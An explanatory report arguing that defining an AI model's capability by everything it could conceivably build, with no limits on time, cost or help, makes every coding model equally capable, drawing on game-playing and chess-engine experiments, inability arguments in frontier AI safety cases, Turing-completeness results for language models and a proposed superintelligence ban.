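# Why unbounded constructive definitions of AI capability become trivial, and which limits repair them

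## What it means to count the things a model could build as its capability

People who develop, test or regulate artificial intelligence often have to make capability claims, which state what a system can and cannot do. They usually support these claims by giving the system a task and scoring the result. But some AI systems can also write software and train other AI systems, and the things they build may do a task that they do badly themselves. Under a constructive definition of capability, a system is capable of a task if it could make something that does the task. This idea is reasonable, but without limits on resources or help, every system that can program counts as capable of much the same tasks.

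### Models, programs and machines

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. A training run produces those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model does better on example data. A language model takes in text and produces text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Code is text, so a language model can write programs.

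An agent is a model inside a loop that lets it act. The model's output goes to a tool, such as a code editor or a web browser, and the result comes back as input for the model's next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programming.

A universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing described one in 1936, and an ordinary laptop comes close, lacking only unlimited memory. The same laptop can play chess or forecast the weather, depending on what someone installs on it. Few people would say that a new laptop can forecast the weather, even though it lacks only the program. Whether to count such abilities becomes a practical problem when the system can write the program itself.

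### Inability claims

An inability claim is a claim that a model lacks a given dangerous capability. Developers usually make one to justify a release. The claim is attractive because a model that cannot help anyone break into a power station's computers is safe in that respect, whatever its users ask for.

The claim is normally part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and aviation and the railways use it too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a possible safety case for a general-purpose AI system and based it on inability, meaning that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

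Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument in detail for cyberattacks. They define inability as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A control argument relies instead on the safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the model consistently not doing X even though it could.

The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides that risk into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. A developer has to examine at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. Each risk model is then matched with proxy tasks, which are tests that evaluators can run and that should predict performance in a real attack. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI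 system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The claim holds if the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

Each step down adds an assumption, and Goemans and colleagues list ways these assumptions can fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly. They may also fail to draw out everything the model can do, which is called underelicitation. To guard against this, they may need to try many prompts, give the model tools, and train it further on relevant examples.

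The template touches on building when it considers an attacker with technical skills, who could construct an agent around the model and might achieve more with it than by talking to the model directly. Goemans and colleagues want a separate test for this scenario, in which a person rather than the model does the building. An agent under test may also write scripts as it works, so an automated test will pick up some of what the model can build, but only as much as fits within the time and tools provided. If a model could produce a working attack program after a week of drafting and debugging, a two-hour test might show little sign of it.

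The AI Security Institute, a British government body, worked on the template and published a plain-language companion to it. The companion, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, adds that anyone who cites capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, even if they haven't written it out. It says the argument suits systems with low enough capabilities, and that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the thresholds for danger, because small errors in the tests or thresholds then matter more.

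Models have become far stronger since 2024, so in 2026 that caution applies to more of them, and a developer is more likely to need safeguards as part of the argument. The AI Security Institute expects that arguments from safeguards will usually still depend on some claim about what the system cannot do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats a safety case as a document to be kept up to date from the start of development until the system is retired, so a developer has to keep reviewing an inability claim after release. This matters particularly for claims about what a model can build, because better tools can let the same model build more.

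### A poor player that writes a good one

A model may be able to get more done than its score on a task suggests. The clearest evidence from a harmless domain comes from games. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models. In a public chess competition between AI models, 78% of Flash's losses were due to illegal moves.

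The researchers measured Flash in two ways on 16 one-player text games. First, Flash played the games itself, reading each position as text and naming a move. Then it wrote a Python program for each game, and the program played without a language model. Flash and its program each had 20 attempts per game.

Flash did not write these programs in one go. It produced a draft, the draft played, a further step collected the errors, and Flash revised the code. The researchers' search procedure kept many drafts at once and chose which to revise next, balancing drafts that scored well against drafts that had received little attention. It scored each draft as follows:

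- H = 0 if the program made an illegal move
- H = 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's reward, from 0 to 1

A program that plays legally but achieves nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Each game allowed up to 256 rounds of revision. On average, the process took 89.4 rounds and reached an H of 0.939.

The rewards below are for a selection of the games, with GPT-5.2, a larger model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting for comparison.

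| Game | Flash playing | Program written by Flash | GPT-5.2-High playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 0.215 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.107 | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| Peg Jump | 0.325 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Minesweeper | 0.637 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Bandit | 0.398 | 0.459 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.673 | 0.870 | 0.844 |

The overall average understates the change, because Flash already had a perfect score in six of the games. In the other ten, it averages 0.476 when it plays and 0.792 when its programs play. Its Blackjack score does not change, however, and with 20 attempts per game, the small difference in Bandit (a game of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts) may well be noise. Flash's programs also lead GPT-5.2-High only narrowly on average. GPT-5.2-High, which had only five attempts per game because of cost, beat them in five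 games, lost in three and tied in eight.

Part of the improvement comes from the programs never breaking the rules. Only 68% of Flash's own moves in Peg Jump were legal. Lou and colleagues also tried a version in which Flash chose the moves and a program it had written rejected the illegal ones, and that version averaged 0.745. So legality seems to account for more than a third of the gain, and the rest came from letting code choose the moves. The Minesweeper program, for example, uses the numbers on the board to work out which squares must be safe, compares pairs of clues to find more, and picks the square with the lowest estimated risk when nothing is certain. Flash could evidently write this strategy down, even though it did not carry it out reliably move by move.

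There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Lou and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. They supplied the search procedure and the game simulators, and Flash could use the simulators' feedback to see exactly where its drafts went wrong. Few real tasks provide such precise feedback. They also left out two-player games, where they expect a whole strategy to be much harder to put into code.

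Related experiments had similar results, but less of the success can be attributed to the model. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote a game's rules as code, and a standard planning algorithm then searched for good moves. The combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 10 games, four of which the researchers had invented for the study. However, the researchers supplied the planner, and much of the playing strength presumably came from it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but also reports that code can correctly predict the course of randomly played games and still be inadequate for playing well.

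Coding agents can build programs that play chess well. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) describe 34 such programs, called chess engines, that Claude Code and Codex built in 17 programming languages with no chess advice from the person prompting them. The strongest, a Java engine by Claude Code, took three prompts and about two dollars' worth of tokens at a uniform price. In matches against five reference engines, it reached 2096 ± 132 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. Acher and Jézéquel place that between a solid club player and a weak expert.

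The study doesn't measure how well the same models play chess themselves, so the comparison is incomplete. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These can't supply the missing figure, because they are for different models and use the scale of the online chess site Lichess, and Elo ratings from different pools of players can't be compared directly. They do show that the strongest language models of late 2026 play chess respectably, so the familiar claim that a model can be hopeless at chess but write a fine engine needs new measurements before anyone relies on it.

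### Direct and constructive capability

The *AutoHarness* experiment produced two scores for the same model, Flash, at the game 2048. They measure what this report calls direct and constructive capability. Direct capability is what a model achieves through its own outputs, without first building a program or model to do the task. Flash's score of 0.215 measures this. Constructive capability is what a model achieves by building an artefact, meaning a program or trained model, that then does the task. The score of 0.912 measures this, and the artefact is a file of Python code.

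The line between them is not perfectly sharp. When Flash chooses the moves and a program it wrote throws out the illegal ones, both contribute to the score. It seems best to count such a score as constructive, since it depends on something Flash had to build beforehand, but any report of the score should describe the arrangement.

It also matters who built the system. Bhaskar and colleagues trained QUEEN, a small language model that plays chess at a rating of 2697. To start teaching it to explain moves, they used examples from GPT-5.6-Sol, a much weaker player. QUEEN's rating is no evidence of what Sol could build, because the researchers designed the training and an existing chess network supplied much of the chess knowledge. A variant that started without Sol's examples improved along a similar path.

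A definition of capability is trivial if it gives the same verdict for every system people want to compare. Suppose a reviewer is assessing three models, and the definition counts all three as capable of playing 2048, forging bank records and designing a nerve agent. Each verdict might be defensible under the definition, but the reviewer would have no grounds for treating one model differently from another. A definition under which no model is ever capable of anything would be just as useless, and more dangerous, because every claim that a model can't do something would count as true.

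A definition of capability should count what a model can actually build and still distinguish one model from another. If it covers only direct capability, Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a poor player of 2048, although Flash can write a program that plays the game well. But a definition that covers anything a model could conceivably build, with unlimited resources and anyone's help, no longer distinguishes Flash from almost all other models that write code.

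## Write the definition out and derive the collapse

Gemini 2.5 Flash can play 2048 well in the constructive sense, because it wrote a program that does. The unbounded constructive definition extends this reasoning from programs that a model has written to programs that it could write:

> A model M is capable of a task T if and only if there is an artefact p such that M could produce p and p does T.

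A task here is a set of instances plus a rule that determines which answers are correct. For example, sorting numbers is a task, and each list of numbers is an instance. An artefact does the task if it answers every instance correctly, however long that takes. Trained models count as programs.

The definition requires only that a suitable artefact exist, not that anyone has seen it. Inability claims are therefore very strong, because "M is incapable of T" means that M could not produce any of the programs that do T. There are usually infinitely many such programs, and a tester can examine only a few.

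### The argument in steps

Let a general coder be a model that can write programs in an ordinary programming language, such as Python, on any subject. The argument then runs as follows:

1. M is capable of T if, and only if, there is an artefact p such that M could produce p, and p does T.
2. Every artefact is a finite program.
3. Every general coder could produce every finite program.
4. So if any program does T, every general coder is capable of T (from 1 and 3).
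5. If no program does T, no general coder is capable of T (from 1 and 2).
6. So all general coders are capable of exactly the same tasks, namely the ones that some program does.

By step 6, the argument no longer depends on M. The model's size, the quality of its training, and whether its programs usually work make no difference.

Premise 3 carries most of the weight, and it looks false. Surely there are programs that a mediocre coder couldn't write? That depends on what "could" means, and there are at least three natural readings. Premise 3 comes out true on all of them, with some exceptions that come up below. (It concerns what a model can write, so it doesn't rely on the separate claim that a language model can itself act as a universal machine.)

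### "Could" as a non-zero probability

Perhaps a model could produce a program if there is any chance at all that it will. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential function is always positive, so every token has a positive probability of coming next. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so if the model samples from all tokens, every finite program has a positive probability, whatever the prompt.

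In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) show how little this means with an imaginary model called UNIFORM. It ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random, so it has some chance of producing any text that a real language model produces.

The chance is easy to calculate. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a program that is 1,000 tokens long, including the marker that ends it. Each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the right one, so the probability of the program is

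(1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.

Suppose each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe made 10²⁰ attempts per second for 10¹⁸ seconds, which is more than twice the age of the universe. The chance that any of these 10¹¹⁸ attempts succeeded would be about 10⁻⁴⁸⁸². Many different programs do the same task, which helps a little. If only 500 of the tokens had to be right and the rest could be anything, the probability of success in one attempt would rise to 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰.

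A competent model that gives the right token a 99% chance at each of the 1,000 steps would write that exact program about once in 23,000 attempts. The uniform sampler is vastly less likely to write it, but a definition that requires only a probability above zero does not distinguish between the two.

Harding and Sharadin use UNIFORM to argue that having a capability requires some degree of reliability, and they think that very few ability claims are true of it. UNIFORM also provides a quick test for definitions. If a capability claim remains true when the uniform sampler replaces the model, its truth doesn't depend on the model, and the definition behind it is trivial. Passing this test doesn't show that a definition is nontrivial, because it could exclude the uniform sampler and still treat all real coders alike.

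Nobody can act on a risk of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, however great the danger, and a rule that counted it would have to treat a random-number generator as dangerous too. This holds even for some harmful capabilities, like producing hate speech, where Harding and Sharadin accept that it may be worrying if there is any situation in which the model does it.

### "Could" as "some prompt would yield it"

If we say a model can produce a program whenever some prompt would get it to, then every competent coding model can produce any program short enough to fit in a prompt, because the prompt can contain the program. If a user pastes in a chess engine and asks for an exact copy, the model will supply a chess engine. The definition is appealing because people who test models often have to try many prompts before they find one that works, and they are right not to conclude much from a single failure.

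This reading excludes the uniform sampler, which ignores its prompt, but it includes a program that returns whatever text it receives. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) similarly note in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it.

Jiang and Haghtalab also proved that many neural networks are surjective, including transformers of the kind behind GPT-style language models. The result holds for "almost all" settings of the network's numbers, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if someone draws the settings from a continuous distribution. The central idea is fairly simple. These networks contain layers of the form

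g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

where x is a list of numbers, f is the calculation that the layer has learned, and LN is a step that rescales its input to a standard size. Because LN keeps the input to f within bounds, the output of f stays within bounds as well. The added x has no such bounds, so it can push the total anywhere. To reach a target y, one needs an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)), and a classic result in topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, guarantees that there is one. The argument works for any continuous f, so the layer need not have learned anything at all.

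As a demonstration, the researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. The article could not have been in GPT-2's training data, so the information came from the input, which they had constructed to produce that sentence.

The theorem assumes that someone can feed the network any numbers they like, but ordinary users can only enter tokens, so it doesn't prove that every output has a prompt that a person could type. The copying argument is better for showing that. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that an input can exist without anyone being able to find it, and that an attacker who uses this method to get a specific text must already know the text in detail.

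Harding and Sharadin give a small example of the same problem. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer, 57, is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model can add.

### "Could" as "enough time and help would yield it"

The unbounded constructive definition in its full form allows any cost and any help. Time alone goes a long way. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

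1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

which approaches 1 as k grows, as long as q is above zero. The uniform sampler would need about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts on average to hit the 1,000-token program, but the definition sets no deadline. Something would also have to recognise the right program when it turned up, and that counts as help.

A system that can code has a neater method: it can write a short program that lists every possible text in order of length and tries to run each one. Some of these will run forever, so the listing program runs each candidate for a short time, moves on, and returns later to run it for longer. It eventually reaches every program. If help is unlimited, none of this is necessary, since a human expert can write the desired program and send it to the system.

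A weak coder would need more time or more help than a strong one. The definition leaves out this difference, which is exactly what a reviewer would like to know.

| Reading of "could produce p" | Does the uniform sampler qualify? | Does a program that repeats its input qualify? | Do all general coders qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p has a non-zero probability | Yes | Only if its input is p | Yes |
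| Some prompt would yield p | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enough time and help would yield p | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Questions with a single answer

The collapse is even easier to see when a task has only one instance, such as answering whether the decimal digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is even. The question has a definite answer, but the position is far too remote for any known method of calculation to reach. Of two programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", one is correct. Any general coder can write both, so under the definition, every general coder is capable of answering the question.

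The same argument works for any fixed list of questions. An exam with 100 four-option multiple-choice questions has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible answer sheets. One of these is perfect, and a short program can print it. So every general coder is capable of a perfect score on every such exam, including exams that nobody has written yet.

The single-answer case is harder to repair than the others because these programs are tiny. A coder can write "print yes" in a second, with no help and near-perfect reliability, so a limit on cost or effort doesn't exclude it. But the coder has no way to tell which of the two programs is correct.

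Cryptographers ran into this problem long ago. A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, say n bits, and a collision is a pair of different messages with the same result. Many security systems rely on nobody being able to find one. But there are only 2ⁿ possible results and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 messages of at most n bits, so collisions must exist. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that a short, fast program that prints a collision therefore always exists, because it can have the collision "hardwired in". People might not know how to write that program. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that when people call the hash function SHA-512 collision resistant, they mean that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has such a program.

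One of Rogaway's examples was SHA-1, an older hash function for which nobody had published a collision when he wrote. Researchers published one in 2017. The short program that prints it had always existed in the mathematical sense, so nothing changed that year under an existence-based definition, even though a great deal changed for everyone who relied on SHA-1.

Cryptographers usually repair this by using a key to pick a hash function at random from a large family. The attacking program receives the key and has to find a collision for that function. Its score is the probability of success over all keys, so a program with one collision built in will usually fail. Capability claims can be repaired similarly, by testing an artefact on new instances that its builder could not have seen. This works for tasks with many instances, such as factoring large numbers, but not for a question with only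 one instance.

Rogaway wasn't satisfied with keys, because functions like SHA-1 are fixed rather than drawn at random. He proposed rewording the theorems instead. In the traditional wording, if an effective attack on a security system exists, then so does a program that finds collisions. This statement is always true and therefore worthless. Rogaway's version gives an explicit method for turning any attack that someone knows into a collision that they know. A reviewer of a capability claim can similarly ask to see the artefact, or at least the procedure that reliably produces it.

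### Builders that build builders

A model can build the final artefact indirectly, by writing a program that trains a second model, which then writes the program that does the task. Such chains can be any length.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the effect in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which considers three forms a superhuman intelligence might take: one that thinks much faster than people do, one that combines many smaller minds, and one that thinks better rather than faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that the three forms are good at different tasks and so have different "direct reach". But each could eventually create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

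Bostrom also places present-day humanity in the same class, assuming that people will eventually build some form of superintelligence. By this standard, a village of medieval farmers might qualify too, given enough centuries. But he adds that the three superintelligences are in one sense closer to each other, because any of them could create the others faster than present-day humanity could create any of them. Taking time into account therefore restores the distinction between the superintelligences and humanity.

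Chains add no new tasks to the unbounded definition, which already covers everything a program can do, but they matter more when someone tries to repair it. Suppose a reviewer counts only artefacts that the model can write in 1,000 tokens. A 1,000-token program can still start a training run that produces a model with billions of parameters, or list all other programs. A limit on the first link alone therefore excludes very little, and any useful limit has to cover the whole chain, up to the artefact that does the task.

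### Where the collapse stops

Some tasks are impossible for every program. The best-known example is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program will ever stop running. If a program H could always do this, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about D. No general coder is capable of this task, on any reading of "could", so the task doesn't help to tell general coders apart. Only the general task is impossible, because for any single program and input the answer is either yes or no, and the single-answer trick applies.

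Keeping a fact secret doesn't prevent the collapse if the fact never changes. If a safe has a permanent six-digit combination, one of the million programs that print a six-digit number prints the right one, and any coder could write it. But if the safe picks a new combination at random before each attempt, a fixed program will open it about once in a million tries. So the collapse stops where the answer depends on something that changes and that the program can't find out.

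Whether a general coder "could" do a physical task depends on the equipment available. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) distinguishes between a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, and the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, including speech and writing. Even a superintelligence initially has access only to the peripheral systems that already exist. For example, a program can't bake bread without an oven and a way to operate it. But if there is a suitable robot, some program can control it to bake bread, and every general coder "could" write that program.

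Premise 3 also has technical limits, because many systems don't sample from all tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. All other tokens get a probability of exactly zero. With k = 50, a model can produce at most 50¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, different texts of 1,000 tokens per prompt, out of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ that its vocabulary allows. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, leaves one text per prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab note that a positive probability for every output does not carry over to deterministic methods like this.

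So truncated sampling blocks the proof that relies on non-zero probabilities, but it doesn't yield a good definition. The person running the model chooses the sampling method and can easily change it, and Harding and Sharadin treat it as part of the test conditions, separate from the model. Even with truncated sampling, a different prompt may bring the missing programs back.

Strictly speaking, length limits also break premise 3. A language model typically has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. If a program has to fit into one window, the model can produce only finitely many programs, and a model with a larger window may count as capable of more. The definition then distinguishes between models, but only by window size and not by how well they write programs. The limit is also easy to get around, because an agent can save a long program to a file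 piece by piece, and a short program can often generate a longer one.

### Does anyone hold the unbounded definition?

It's natural to object that this is a straw man. Nobody who worries about dangerous capabilities is thinking of random typing or programs that print "yes", and it would be hard to find anyone who explicitly defends the unbounded definition.

However, some people do write definitions without these limits. Harding and Sharadin describe an "orthodox analysis", on which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. They suggest that machine learning practitioners work with this conception. Requiring reliability rules out the uniform sampler, but nothing restricts the background conditions, which include the prompt and any outside system that runs the model's code. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from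 questions to inputs. Such a function could work out the answer and put it in the prompt with an instruction to repeat it. Read literally, the analysis therefore makes every model that can follow this instruction capable of every task that a program can do. Harding and Sharadin themselves reject the analysis, partly because of coincidental successes like the answer 57.

Safety documents have similar gaps. The template by Goemans and colleagues defines inability as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", without mentioning time, money or help. In practice the proxy tasks set limits, but a reader who sees only the definition won't know what they are.

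The problem is more serious in legislation, because people can go to prison over the meaning of a word. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. According to Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill's definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or has "sufficient capabilities to plan and ...". The quoted wording sets no limit on the resources or help the system may use. If some program with internet access could destroy or disempower humanity, then on the unbounded reading, every general coder is already a superintelligence.

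According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. If a model's capabilities include those of everything it could build, the agency would have to remove its ability to program.

A court would presumably not read the bill that way, and the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. But a vague definition encourages extreme readings from both sides. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That complaint is about traits listed in the bill, not what a model could build, but a definition without limits would make a similar complaint much easier for critics to make.

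The objection is right that most people have some limits in mind, but they don't write those limits down. Two people can therefore agree on a sentence like "the model is not capable of building malware" while one is thinking of an afternoon's work and the other of a year's work by a well-funded team.

### Can a strong coder really build almost anything?

Another objection is that the conclusion is correct but isn't a problem. The best coding agents are now very good. If they can build almost anything, the definition may give the right answer, and the differences between models may never have been that important.

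A reviewer in 2026 should not assume that a program is beyond a model just because the model does the task badly by itself. But the evidence so far shows that models' ability to write such programs has limits. Flash wrote a perfect program for Peg Jump, but its Blackjack program did no better than Flash itself, even though Flash had a simulator to learn from. Much stronger chess programs exist than the best engine in Acher and Jézéquel's study. Under the unbounded definition, the agent that built that engine was equally capable of building them, and this would be true even if its engine had lost every game.

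The main weakness of the objection is that the unbounded definition provides no evidence for it. Even if some model can build almost anything, the definition gives the same result for a model that can barely write a loop. A definition with limits could support the claim. It can distinguish an agent that builds a working program in an hour for two dollars from one that fails after a month with expert help. If every agent succeeds within the hour, the reviewer learns something about the agents from that result too.

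## Separate the argument from Turing completeness

The collapse of the unbounded constructive definition resembles Turing completeness, the ability of any ordinary computer to run any program. Researchers have proved that something similar holds for language models, even untrained ones. The collapse is different, though, because constructive capability is about producing a program rather than running one that someone supplies.

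### Turing's universal machine

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Most of these machines do only one job, such as adding two numbers. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) sets out the table for a machine, U, that can do the job of any other.

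Before U starts, its tape contains a description of the other machine, written as a list of instructions. U repeatedly finds the latest record of what the other machine is doing, searches the list for the instruction that applies, carries it out, and writes down the result as a new record. U never has to produce an instruction, because whoever prepares the tape has supplied them all.

*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) gives a standard definition of Turing completeness. A collection of objects is Turing complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, the collection contains an object that computes it. For a programming language, the objects are all the programs one could write in it, and for U, they are all the tapes one could prepare for it.

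Turing completeness guarantees that a suitable program exists, but not that it runs in a reasonable time or that anyone can find it. In *Programming Epigrams From Perlis*, the computer scientist Alan Perlis warned of a "Turing tar-pit" where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". For example, somebody could in principle write a tape that makes U work out a company's payroll, but it would cost the company more than it was worth.

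### Turning a language model into a universal machine

A universal machine needs memory that can grow without limit, but a language model can read only the text that fits in its context window. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) gets around this limit by changing which part of the text the model reads.

Normally, a model reads the most recent text and adds a token to the end. Once the text outgrows the window, the model can no longer read the beginning. In the modified procedure, the model starts reading at the beginning but still writes at the end. The window then moves forward by one symbol, so the model eventually reads everything, including its own output, and the text serves as its memory.

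This procedure works in the same way as a Lag system, a model of computation that dates from 1963. A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, it looks at the first few symbols, finds the rule that matches them, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. Here is a toy example with four rules:

- 00 → 1
- 01 → 1
- 10 → 0
- 11 → 0

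If the string is 001, the system turns it into 011, then 111, then 110. After three steps, it has replaced every 0 with a 1 and every 1 with a 0.

A Lag system uses its string as a circular queue, removing symbols from the front and adding their replacements at the back. A Turing machine can move in both directions, and a Lag system can simulate this by cycling through the string until the right symbol returns to the front.

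Lewandowski and colleagues translated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Each rule reads two symbols. 1,843 of the rules output one symbol, which keeps the string the same length, and the other 14 output two, which makes it grow. Without those 14 rules, the memory could never exceed the length of the input, and the system would not be universal.

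The proof then requires only a finite check. If a language model gives the right output for each of the 1,857 pairs of symbols, and always gives the same output for the same pair, it can carry out any computation that the universal machine can, however long, because every step uses one of these rules. To make the output predictable, the researchers used greedy decoding and fixed all random seeds.

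### Where the rules come from

The model still has to be given the rules. The researchers first used a Llama 4 model with openly available weights and put all 1,857 rules in its system prompt, a fixed instruction that comes before the input at every step. A pair of tokens represents each symbol. An automated search revised the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback, until the model got every rule right.

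They then tested untrained networks, whose internal numbers are random. These can't follow written instructions, so the researchers trained a codebook instead and left the untrained network unchanged. The codebook consists of two other networks, one that turns each symbol into a list of numbers as input for the untrained network and one that turns the output back into a symbol. The researchers tried three kinds of network and 30 random initialisations. With 64 numbers per symbol, every attempt succeeded within the limit of 20,000 training rounds, and some took only about 1,000.

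The random network does some of the computation, because the codebook encodes one symbol at a time but each rule depends on two, so the network has to combine them. But a random network doesn't combine symbols in any useful way by itself. The training procedure used the complete list of rules to search for an encoding that made the network's output match them. A codebook for 250 symbols (the 249 plus a stop signal), at 64 numbers each, contains 16,000 numbers, which is ample room for the content of 1,857 short rules.

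Even with the prompt or codebook, the result is only a universal machine. To make it play chess, someone would still have to write a chess program, translate it into the machine's symbols, and put it in the string.

The method goes back to Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini's *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), which used 2,027 rules and a system prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google has since retired that model, so nobody outside the company can check the result any more. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore switched to a model with open weights.

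In the same year, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, designed a transformer on paper that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt is a program, which the user has to write in full. Its language is very simple, with instructions for moving along two tapes, writing a 0 or 1, and jumping to another instruction. The transformer executes the program by writing out the steps in a chain of thought. The same prompt has to work for every input, and there can be infinitely many inputs, so the prompt can't just list the answers.

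### A property that trained and untrained networks share

If trained and untrained networks are both universal, universality can't rank Llama 4, which can write a working Python script on request, above a random network, which can't write a sentence. If being capable of a task only meant being able to run some program that does it, both networks would be capable of everything that programs can do. That definition would be trivial for the same reason as the unbounded constructive definition, because the result would depend on which programs exist and not on the model. It would still exclude the uniform sampler, which can't follow a rule.

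Much of the computing power also comes from the software around the network. Cui and colleagues compared different ways of handling text that doesn't fit into a fixed context window:

- If the software replaces older text with a summary, as some coding agents do, the system has a fixed amount of memory. It can't even check reliably whether two strings are identical if they can be any length.
- If the software lets the model read from the front of the string and add one token at the end, a suitable transformer can do any computation whose memory needs grow in proportion to the input.
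- If the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the transformer does. Cui and colleagues call such a system "trivially powerful".

This helps explain why researchers seem to contradict each other. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed numerical precision is not Turing complete, even with a chain of thought. One reason is that its representations of positions in a text start to repeat when the text gets long enough. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid this problem because their model reads only two symbols of the string at a time, and the surrounding software stores the rest. Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent that combines transformers with a memory and a few simple tools can be Turing complete.

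A reviewer who asks whether a coding agent is Turing complete will therefore learn very little. Almost any coding agent can run Python, so the answer is yes, and it would still be yes with a much worse model.

### Are all failures failures of prompting?

Lewandowski and colleagues think training is useful because it improves programmability, meaning how easy it is to direct a system's behaviour. People can direct a trained model in English, but they need a specially constructed codebook to direct a random network. In the talk *Language Models and Computation*, Schuurmans (2025) similarly said that combining informal language with formal computation doesn't change what is computable, but gives people new ways to get the behaviour they want.

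Lewandowski and colleagues go further and conclude that, since there is a prompt for every computable behaviour, one can in principle blame any failure of a language model on the prompt. They apply this to published reports that language models can't plan or reason, and argue that such failures don't reveal any inherent computational limit.

A failed prompt is weak evidence of inability. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the final value of a variable that changes several times in a piece of code. The models did better when comments in the code recorded each change. They had not been retrained, so at least some of the earlier failures were due to how the task was presented.

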